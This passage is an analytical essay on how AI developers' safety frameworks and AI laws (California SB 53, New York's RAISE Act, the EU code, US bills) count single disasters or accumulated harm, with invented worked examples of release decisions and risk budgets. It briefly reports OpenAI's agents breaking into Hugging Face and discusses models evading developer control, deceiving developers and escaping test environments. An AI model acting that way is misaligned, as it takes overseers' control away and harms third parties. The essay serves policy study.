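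### Which risks count at all?

An overall judgement can cover only the risks the developer chooses to assess. Anthropic assesses a small number because it believes that studying a few threats closely produces better safeguards and analysis than covering many thinly, and that some of those safeguards will help against other threats. It favours threats that combine great damage with high likelihood, clearly involve AI, and look realistic given history. It also prioritises threats that would come with little warning, since prevention matters most for those. It sometimes roughly estimates expected damage, and otherwise reasons informally.

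Like a risk matrix, this is a sensible way to decide what to study first but a weaker basis for an overall judgement. Williams and Freund note that the February rewrite of Anthropic's policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Six months later, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating and gave cyber attacks by its own models as the reason.

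OpenAI is more explicit about what it leaves out. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk gets its own thresholds only if it meets five criteria:

- It is plausible, meaning that someone can describe how AI would cause the harm.
- It is measurable, so that tests can track the relevant abilities.
- It is severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
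- It is "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, without frontier AI.
- It is "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel the harm at once or that there is no feasible way to repair it.

Three domains met the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

The fifth criterion excludes much of the harm that accumulates gradually. If a model helped fraudsters take $2,000 from each of 100 million people over several years, the $200 billion total would be severe by OpenAI's definition. But the fraud would probably not meet the fifth criterion, because the losses would come gradually and banks could repay many of them. One argument for excluding such harm is that people have time to respond to it and a company can handle fraud under its ordinary misuse rules. That argument is weaker for changes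 that are easy to reverse at first but become harder to reverse as society grows more dependent on AI.

Under the first version of OpenAI's framework, a model's overall risk was the highest rating it received in any domain. In 2024, for example, OpenAI rated GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low in every other domain, so its overall rating was "medium". A model with four medium ratings would have received the same overall rating. The 2025 framework instead sets "high" and "critical" thresholds in each domain, and a group of senior staff advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

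In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Safety cases are better than a list of thresholds for examining compounding risk, because one argument can cover several dangers and the safeguards they share. However, the writers could leave out the connections between dangers, or a company could write a separate case for each domain and never combine them.

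Google DeepMind also sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, for each domain. The third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) added one for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. This harm can build up over many conversations, so Google DeepMind's thresholds cover some cumulative harm that OpenAI's criteria would probably exclude.

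When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing it. The company has extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. It describes its risk assessments as holistic and says they end in an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. A holistic assessment considers more evidence than a single test score, but it does not by itself limit the combined risk from all domains.

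Researchers who examined developers' practices found in April 2026 that developers often had no criteria for accepting overall risk, or only implicit ones. Anthropic's policy fits that description, since it requires an overall assessment but doesn't specify a level of overall risk that would stop a release.

### Risk compared with what already exists

Developers also have to decide what to compare a model with. One option is to count only marginal risk, the risk that the release adds. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already free to download, withholding the new one may protect nobody, because attackers will use the existing model.

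Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument. It argues that total risk depends on every developer, so if one company paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose much of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. This is a real collective action problem, but the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its models, and each of its competitors can make it too.

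The marginal risk argument is weakest when two developers each point to the other's model. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and an attacker with access to either has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses the other and the chance is still 5%. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although together they create a 5% risk that would disappear if both withdrew their models.

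Small increases in risk can also add up over successive releases. Suppose each new model adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and developers approve any release that adds less than 0.5 points. Every release passes, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. After ten releases, the added chance is 3 percentage points, six times the limit for a single release.

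Marginal comparisons also give developers an incentive to report a small marginal risk. Williams and Freund trace how this affected Anthropic's policy. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund argue that a company whose policy included both a promise to pause and such an exception would be tempted to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

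Anthropic's main answer is to also report absolute risk, which it defined in February as the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. In the example of the two companies, each would have to report 5% instead of zero. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

Anthropic applies further rules if the industry-wide risk is high and it wants to proceed partly because its own marginal risk is low. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the low marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. These rules make it harder to hide a dangerous total risk by citing only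 the small increase from each release, but they don't prevent further releases. After the tenth release in the example, Anthropic would have to disclose the accumulated three percentage points of risk, but its directors could still approve an eleventh.

A fixed baseline would also show how risk accumulates across releases. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and suggests comparing a model's help with what a team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline for its "net new" criterion. Against a fixed baseline, the second release in the earlier example would already exceed the 0.5-point limit, because the two releases together add 0.6 points.

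As a fixed baseline ages, a company may have to hold back a model because of dangers that other companies' products have already created, even though holding it back may do little good. A developer therefore needs both a marginal figure, which shows what it can change alone, and a fixed-baseline figure, which shows how much risk the industry has added since the starting date.

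## Do AI laws count single disasters or accumulated harm?

Current American AI laws count single disasters. California's law covers only harm that reaches a fixed size in one incident, and New York has adopted the same definition. The European Union's code of practice has no such test. Developers following it should judge their overall risk, but they can decide how much risk is acceptable.

### California's definition

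California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

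- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The figures themselves are fairly low. On the British risk register, 51 deaths or a $1 billion loss would be a "moderate" impact, the third of five levels. The other conditions exclude much more, as these invented cases show:

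| Harm | Does it meet California's definition? |
|---|---|
| An AI agent acting alone steals $1.2 billion from a bank in one break-in | Yes |
| AI agents acting alone steal $600 each from 2 million people in unconnected frauds | No. The total is $1.2 billion, but each incident is tiny |
| A gang directs a model step by step through a $1.2 billion cyberattack | Probably not, because people supervised the model |
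| A model helps ten groups make chemical weapons, and each group kills 20 people | No. 200 people die, but only 20 in each incident |
| A model's bad medical advice kills 500 people over five years | No. The deaths are separate, and bad advice is not on the list |

The developer would probably still have to assess the chemical weapons risk, because a model that can help kill 20 people might also help kill 60. The same reasoning doesn't apply to small frauds, because a model could enable millions of them without making a billion-dollar theft likely.

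SB 53 doesn't define "incident". A malicious program that spreads to 10,000 companies in a day looks like one incident, but a hundred gangs using the same software flaw over six months could count as one incident or a hundred. Until a court or regulator settles this, developers can choose the narrower reading.

A developer can still assess many scenarios together under a single-incident test. The test limits which outcomes count, but the developer can combine the probabilities of all the ways to reach them and account for safeguards that fail together. The definition excludes harm that accumulates from small incidents and the extra damage when two separate incidents make each other worse.

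SB 53 doesn't require developers to combine the probabilities, though. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities and review their assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so a developer that assesses each route to catastrophe separately can comply.

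One exclusion lets a developer ignore the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source isn't a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models. Two companies therefore can't each dismiss this risk by saying the other's model already provides similar information.

### What California removed from the draft

An earlier draft would have covered some accumulated harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the version of 8 July 2025, which counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". Under that wording, one organised and largely automated fraud against 2 million people could have counted as a scheme, but millions of unconnected frauds would not have counted.

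The draft also covered models that assisted in a cyberattack, while the final law covers only models that carry out the attack without meaningful human oversight. But the final law covers smaller disasters, because it lowers the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

Legislators also narrowed the duty to report incidents. The July draft would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, but the final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. Developers must likewise report a loss of control only if it leads to death or bodily injury, whereas the draft had also covered financial damage.

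Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would not qualify as a loss of control under SB 53. It might fall under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But that clause applies only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which a developer could dispute.

These gaps affect the law's main purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that SB 53 aims to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported across all developers. That summary could show small failures accumulating, but developers don't have to report most failures that injure nobody.

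### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", without the single-incident wording. An amendment replaced it with California's "catastrophic risk", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* states that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the two states now use the same definition.

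The bill that Illinois passed in 2026 also refers to a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A shared definition saves companies from preparing three different assessments, but all three laws then omit the same harms.

### Europe's overall risk

The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the consultancy Emergo by UL, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be an impact that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", for example through other companies' products that use the model. The definition contains no casualty figure and does not mention an incident. Millions of small frauds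 could fit it, because a model's reach is part of the definition.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the Act. The code is voluntary, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* by the experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks.

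The code lists "compounding or cascading" effects among the features that can make a risk systemic, meaning that the risk can trigger other systemic risks or a chain reaction. Other listed features are that the risk grows with a model's reach and that it is hard to reverse. A developer that follows the code has a reason to examine connections that California's definition doesn't mention.

Developers must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. They may express the result as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another suitable form, and they may use words instead of numbers. A rating of "moderate" could therefore meet this requirement, even though a single rating doesn't show rare, very large losses.

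The developer must then decide whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers define their own risk tiers in advance and may proceed only if all the systemic risks are acceptable. These requirements go further than California's or New York's, but the code doesn't specify how to combine the risks or how large the total may be.

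The code also requires a safety margin, but doesn't say how large, to allow for limitations and uncertainties in the assessment, later changes to the model, and safeguards that people might get around. Suppose a developer's limit for each risk is 1% and its past estimates have been too low by up to a factor of three. A reasonable margin would require each estimate to be no more than about 0.33%. Ten risks that just met this requirement could still add up to 3.3%, so the overall risk needs its own limit and margin.

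### The proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law that, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out, did not require the harm to come from a single incident. In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which added a single-incident requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's figures and nearly the same list of conduct. The sponsors' summary, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), applies the requirement to deaths and injuries as well as property damage.

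Unlike California's law, the July bill also contained a test of acceptable risk. A developer's safeguards were adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This resembles comparing expected values, and it would be hard to do without considering several catastrophic risks together.

But under the test any benefit can count, however small and widely spread, while the only harms that count are catastrophic risks. Suppose a model saves 50 million people $100 each, for a total benefit of $5 billion. It also enables $4 billion of small frauds and creates a 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Overall, the model's expected harm exceeds its benefit by $1 billion. The bill's test leaves out the frauds, so the model passes with a net benefit of $3 billion.

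The bill's wording on weapons covers only help that is "not publicly available", which could also weaken California's rule about pointing to other models. If a competitor's free model gives the same help, a developer might argue that the help is already public, although the bill keeps California's narrower exclusion for information.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and it now has two rivals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider FRONTIER the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. A regulator with that power could refuse a model because of its accumulated effects only if the legal test for approval covered them.

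The third proposal is the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, gives no casualty or damage figure. It describes an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", which would be difficult to use against harm that builds up over years. The proposal might reach such harm through liability instead. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Courts could then handle small harms one at a time, and the total compensation a developer owed would grow with the number of victims. However, many people who lose $600 would never sue, and a criminal's deliberate use of a model for fraud might not count as an unintended action.

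### Britain has not set a limit

Britain has no law of this kind. In November 2026, a House of Commons committee called for one in its report *Guardrails for Growth*. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses the committee found. The first is that nobody has defined unacceptable harms or risk thresholds. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

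The committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept, because ministers answer to Parliament. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. This would fill a gap in the other two approaches. California defines how large a catastrophe must be but sets no acceptable probability, and the EU code lets the developer decide both.

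A usable limit would have to specify a size of harm, a probability and a period, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people. Ministers would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each model, each company or the whole industry. If ten companies each reached the limit and their risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one such incident would be about 1 in 1,000.

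### For and against the single-incident test

The main argument for a single-incident test is that people can tell when it has been met. An incident has a date, a place, and usually an identifiable model. California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and such a deadline would be hard to apply to a gradual trend. Companies that face fines also need to know in advance what the law covers.

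A cumulative test without further limits would also cover almost any popular product. If a model with a billion users caused each an average loss of just over $1, the total would pass $1 billion. Legislators would have to specify a period for counting harm, decide what would have happened without the model, and say whether its benefits count.

Establishing cause and responsibility is even harder. Suppose criminals use AI in a million frauds that cost $1.5 billion in total, but 60% of the losses would have occurred anyway. AI then caused $600 million of the losses. If three developers' models account for 50%, 30% and 20% of that, their shares are $300 million, $180 million and $120 million, and each developer would dispute its share. If a cumulative test applied California's $1 billion threshold to each developer separately, none of them would meet it.

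Courts have sometimes found ways around these difficulties, which also arise outside AI. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman blamed her illness on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she could not identify the manufacturer. California's Supreme Court allowed her to seek damages from several makers in proportion to their shares of the market. AI companies often keep records of how people use their models, which might make it easier to trace responsibility. Records would help much less with downloadable models that criminals run on their own computers.

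Supporters of a narrow test can also point out that other laws already deal with individual cases of fraud and faulty products. But a police officer or bank handling a $600 theft has little reason to investigate how much one model has contributed to all such thefts. A narrow definition also gives developers a reason to assign their safety staff to the harms the law counts.

This choice matters most when it determines whether the government can block a model. Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, is particularly narrow. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the same two figures, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds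 that only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge. The law firm notes that no incident recently disclosed by a leading developer had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A government with only this power could not block a model whose harm came entirely from small incidents.

One reason to keep such powers narrow is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a broad power to shut down models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made this point in a reaction included in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, although he considered the bill weaker than FRONTIER. A cumulative test would make such abuse easier, because officials could choose the period, the harms and the method of adding them up. thezvi objected to the whole bill, arguing that it would override important state laws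 and offer little enforcement in return.

Reporting doesn't need such a narrow test, because a company that has to file a report can still sell its model. Under the July version of FRONTIER, which drew this distinction, developers would have had to report any loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets this to include any model that breaks out of its test environment, but notes that the government could act only on large events.

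This is a reasonable division as long as someone adds up the reports. A regulator could publish yearly industry-wide estimates of AI-assisted fraud, injuries and escapes from test environments without proving any one company's share. If the fraud total passed $1 billion, legislators could require better safeguards from every developer, even though no single incident had come close to that figure.

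## What would a release decision look like if compounding were counted?

Suppose a company wants to offer a new model to the public. After accounting for its safeguards, it lists five serious events that the model could still cause or help someone cause. The example and its figures are invented.

| Event | Chance per year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers shut down hospital computers nationwide | 0.8% | £2 billion |
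| Ransomware hits thousands of businesses | 0.8% | £2 billion |
| Automated fraud empties bank accounts | 0.8% | £2 billion |
| The company's own AI agents escape a test and damage other firms' systems | 0.5% | £2 billion |
| Terrorists start an epidemic | 0.1% | £50 billion |

### One release, two verdicts

Under the company's policy, no event may have a yearly chance above 1%. All five pass, so a single-scenario assessment approves the release.

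Suppose the policy also limits the chance of at least one such event to 2% a year. If the events are independent, the chance is 2.97% and the release exceeds the limit. Depending on how much the events overlap, the chance could be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.0%, but only heavy overlap would bring it under 2%. Even if the hospital attack and the ransomware always happened in the same year, it could still be as high as 2.2%. If the fraud always happened in those same years too, it would be at most 1.4%.

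A 1% limit on the risk of each of five events conflicts with a 2% limit on their total risk, because the five risks can add up to 5%. To guarantee a total of no more than 2%, the company would have to hold each risk to 0.4%.

American regulators of rocket launches also once set a separate limit for each hazard, as described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). They allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. To simplify licensing, they later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards together. The total allowed risk hardly changed, because the separate limits already added up to 90 in a million.

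### A shared safeguard

The hospital attack and the epidemic would interact, so assume that together they cost £200 billion instead of £52 billion. The company therefore adds a third limit, which caps the chance of losing £100 billion or more in a year at 0.01%. Of the listed events, only this pair could cause such a loss.

If the hospital attack and the epidemic are independent, the chance of both in one year is 0.0008%, far below the limit. Suppose, though, that the company uses one screening system to block requests about both viruses and hacking, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a reliable way past it. In a year when someone does, the hospital attack has a 40% chance and the epidemic a 5% chance. In other years, their chances are about 0.4% and 0.05%. The overall chances are still 0.8% and 0.1%, so the risk register doesn't change, but the chance of both is now 0.02%,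 25 times as high.

| Assumption | At least one event (limit 2%) | Loss of £100 billion or more (limit 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| All five events independent | 2.97% | 0.0008% |
| Independent, epidemic twice as likely | 3.06% | 0.0016% |
| Independent, all three 0.8% estimates halved | 1.79% | 0.0004% |
| Hospital attack and epidemic share one screening system | 2.95% | 0.02% |

The estimates for the three most likely events matter most for the 2% limit. Halving all three reverses the result, while the shared screening system makes almost no difference. The shared system matters most for the limit on very large losses, where it raises the result from about a twelfth of the limit to twice the limit. The size of the combined loss only affects whether the pair counts. If the two harms simply added up to £52 billion, nothing on the list could breach the third limit.

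The company could satisfy the third limit by screening biology and hacking requests with two unrelated systems. That would not lower the total, so the company would still have to make at least some of the common events less likely.

### When one scenario dominates

Counting compounding doesn't always change the release decision. Suppose another company has a model for biological research. One event has a 3% yearly chance, and four others have a 0.02% chance each. The chance of at least one is between 3.00% and 3.08%, however the events are connected. The main risk exceeds the 1% limit on single events, and the total exceeds the 2% limit, so the model fails both tests. If better safeguards cut the main risk to 0.9%, the total would be at most 0.98% and the model would pass both.

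A company can therefore check the probability bounds before it studies how the events are connected. Overlap between events can affect whether the total is within the limit only when the limit lies between the largest single probability and the sum of all the probabilities, as it does for the first company. Pairs of events that are much worse together still need separate analysis.

### What the assessment needs

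The company first needs a set of scenarios that covers most of the risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo based on an expert meeting at Oxford, recommends including failed safeguards and interactions between AI systems as well as misuse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) gives a worked example for cybercrime with ten kinds of attack. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. About 73% of that comes from phishing, email scams and other common crime, which a list of catastrophes would leave out. The paper describes this split as a modelling choice, not a finding.

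The company should next make a table of the links between events. Five events make ten pairs, and for each pair the company should ask whether one event makes the other more likely, whether they depend on the same safeguard, and whether they do more damage together. Most cells may stay empty. Anterola and colleagues add up their ten kinds of attack as if they were separate, but say that a mature model would connect them because, for example, stolen passwords can lead to ransomware. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to help with such decisions.

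The company can use the scenarios and links to draw an exceedance curve and compare it with a limit line like the one Farmer drew for reactors. The curve would need to be a wide band to show the uncertainty. If the true chance of every event in the first example could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, the total would be between 1.5% and 5.9%. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any figure, so part of the curve would rest on little more than judgement.

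The company should set its acceptance rule before it sees the results. Koessler and colleagues call a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm a risk threshold. Their main reason for using one is that it addresses harm to society directly, whereas a capability threshold might track an ability that turns out to be harmless. Setting the threshold early makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a fixed threshold gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, so outsiders have to check them.

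Koessler and colleagues don't want risk thresholds to decide releases automatically, because risk estimates are too unreliable. They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, which companies can test models against. Anterola and colleagues follow this advice. Their lowest proposed threshold for cyber attacks is any reliable sign that a model can complete a 32-step simulated break-in within a fixed computing budget. This threshold would apply even if their dollar estimates were wrong. This approach is sensible for one kind of danger but doesn't limit the total risk. A company could still use its estimate of total risk to trigger further scrutiny, for example by requiring outside tests and the board's approval whenever the estimate exceeds 2%.

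Risk tiers make the response more gradual. Caputo and colleagues suggest levels such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each with safeguards chosen in advance. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (*Safety Frameworks and Standards*, 2025) add that a company should list its options beforehand, such as going ahead, strengthening safeguards, withholding the model or stopping development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommended that one developer, whose limits were only implicit, state a maximum probability and severity for each kind of risk. Those limits would be an improvement, but they would not cap the total risk.

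The rule also needs a safety margin. Caputo and colleagues would make the margin larger where measurement is poor and in the higher tiers, where mistakes do more harm. If the first company's estimates have been too low by a factor of up to 1.5, it should aim for an estimated total of about 1.3% to stay within its 2% limit.

Finally, the company needs triggers for reassessment. Caputo and colleagues would assess a released model again when a dangerous new group appears, when someone discovers a new way past the safeguards, or when new tools make the model more capable. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a score for the damage a model could do:

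score = computing power used in training × autonomy × reach

Reach is the share of users and other systems that the model could affect. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the score quadruples, even though the model hasn't changed. Mehta would recalculate the score whenever reach changes. He would also set a minimum for reach, since an isolated but very capable model would otherwise score almost zero. He designed the system for models that companies use internally and sees public releases as a later extension.

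### Limited access and staged release

The first company could offer its model only to vetted customers. Suppose this cuts the four misuse risks by three quarters. The risk from the company's own agents stays at 0.5%, because it doesn't depend on customers. The total falls to 1.1%, which meets the stricter 1.3% target. If breaches of the screening system also become a quarter as likely, the chance of losing £100 billion falls to 0.005%, half the limit.

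The company's own agents now account for nearly half the total, so better containment would reduce it more than further vetting would. The company also has little room to grow. If misuse rises in proportion to the number of customers, one-third more customers would bring the total to 1.3%. The company can use that increase as the trigger for its next assessment.

Anterola and colleagues compare forms of access in a similar way, again for a model like Claude Mythos Preview:

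| Form of access | Estimated extra cyber harm per year |
|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public access through the developer's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with stronger filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure they take from California's law, although the law applies it to a single incident. The total for public access exceeds that figure even at the low end of their range. Limited access has to remove about 98.5% of the extra harm to get below it. Anterola and colleagues assume in their table that vetting removes over 99%, but they have no data for this and treat it as a target for auditors to check. Real access controls can fall far short of such a target. Anthropic, for example, discovered that contractors had used its models for eleven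 months without the usual filters. The estimates also leave out AI's help to defenders.

A staged release limits the number of users and can also give defenders time to act before attackers get the model. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race over software flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, distribute it and wait for people to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw, or work it out from the published repair, and write a working attack. They keep the advantage of this shorter route if both sides get a better model on the same day, or if neither side gets it. Defenders gain most when they have the new model while attackers are still using the previous one. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release.

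In their calculations, early access for defenders was the best policy for both the defenders and the developer, across the range of abilities they considered plausible. A panel of language models estimated those abilities, so this is weaker evidence than measurements of real attacks. The result also depends on attackers having no equally good model during the early-access period. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) proposes that a company justify that assumption before claiming that restricted access gives defenders time. The company would have to name the groups it expects to delay, list the other models they could use, and state what protection defenders can install and by when.

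Early access for hospitals and businesses may not lower the total risk enough. Suppose they use three months of it to halve the risks of the hospital attack and the ransomware. If the company then releases the model to everyone, the total is 2.2%, still over the limit. Halving the fraud risk as well would bring it to 1.8%, which is under 2% but above the 1.3% target. The company would have to extend the limited stage or find further safeguards.

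### The cost of waiting

The expected loss, including the extra damage when the hospital attack and the epidemic coincide, is about £138 million a year with general access and £42 million with limited access. Delaying general access by three months, with limited access in the meantime, therefore avoids an average of £24 million in losses. If people lose £100 million in benefits such as cheaper services or faster medical research during those months, the delay costs about four times what it saves on average.

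A company that sticks to its limits would wait anyway. It would give up more than the average loss to avoid a rare disaster, as a homeowner does when buying fire insurance. That can be reasonable, but the company should state how much it is giving up. The comparison also leaves out any lasting benefit from defenders fixing flaws during the delay.

Benefits are hard to estimate. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit would justify the risk of one death, and measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies' revenue may not reflect gains such as scientific discoveries. They suggest allowing for larger benefits by setting a higher limit in advance. Caputo and colleagues would keep benefits out of the tiers until researchers can measure them better, so that optimistic sales forecasts can't raise the limit. When several plans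 meet the limit, however, the company should still choose the one that gives up the least benefit.

### A limit over many releases

The same company will soon have another model to release. If each release adds a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe over the time people use the model, each one passes a 1% limit. After twenty independent releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

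A cumulative limit sets a maximum risk for the whole series. A 5% limit would allow ten such releases. To make all twenty, the company would have to keep the risk from each one to about 0.26%.

A developer could apply the limit as a risk budget, with each release using up part of it. *CENTRY* (2026) sets such a budget for a single AI system, divides it among data, hardware and models, and continually estimates how much each has used. A developer could track its own releases in a similar way. If it withdrew a model halfway through the expected period of use, it could return the unused part of that model's share to the budget, unless it had released the weights for download, since it can't recall those.

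The budget needs a time period as well as a percentage, because twenty releases in two years are very different from twenty in twenty years. Aviation regulators set limits per hour of flight, and nuclear regulators set them per reactor per year. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies' business planning, but note that developing a biological weapon can take longer. A yearly budget should therefore include harm that models released that year may cause later.

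A limit on risk per unit of use doesn't limit the total risk either. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents a safe landing. If airlines fly 100 million hours a year at exactly that rate, they should expect one such failure every ten years. If they fly ten times as much, they should expect one a year, even though every flight meets the same standard.

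### Who would hold the limit?

No company can manage this problem alone. If five developers each keep their yearly risk of a serious event to 2%, and those risks are independent, the chance of at least one such event across the industry is 9.6% a year. Koessler and colleagues warn that developers could also justify acting recklessly by pointing to the risks they expect from one another's future models.

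The House of Commons committee, Koessler et al. and Caputo et al. all want public authorities, not companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable. But no authority yet enforces a common limit. Anterola et al. note that California can penalise developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but not for failing to meet a standard shared by all developers.

Mehta proposes a public coordinator modelled on the bodies that monitor risks across the banking system. It would collect reports from every developer and look for shared dependencies, such as a cloud provider, training data or software tools. If one trick defeated the safeguards of two companies' models, the coordinator could warn the other developers. Requirements would tighten across the industry when AI abilities were advancing unusually fast. In the United States, Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security could receive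 the reports and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could assess them, though neither can require developers to submit them.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. No measure of an AI company's risk is as reliable as an audit of a bank's capital, and no remedy comparable to a central bank's emergency lending exists once a dangerous model has spread. Precise-looking scores could also create false confidence. A government might abuse the system by demanding secret access to models or punishing companies it disliked, so Mehta wants legal limits on how officials use the data, and powers that expire unless legislators renew them.

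Someone would also have to divide an industry-wide limit among companies. Equal shares of a 5% limit would give five companies about 1% each and leave nothing for a sixth. If regulators allocated the risk in order of release, companies would hurry to launch before the allowance ran out. Mehta's plan starts with a voluntary pilot, which could produce a first estimate of the industry's total risk before governments had to decide how to divide the limit.
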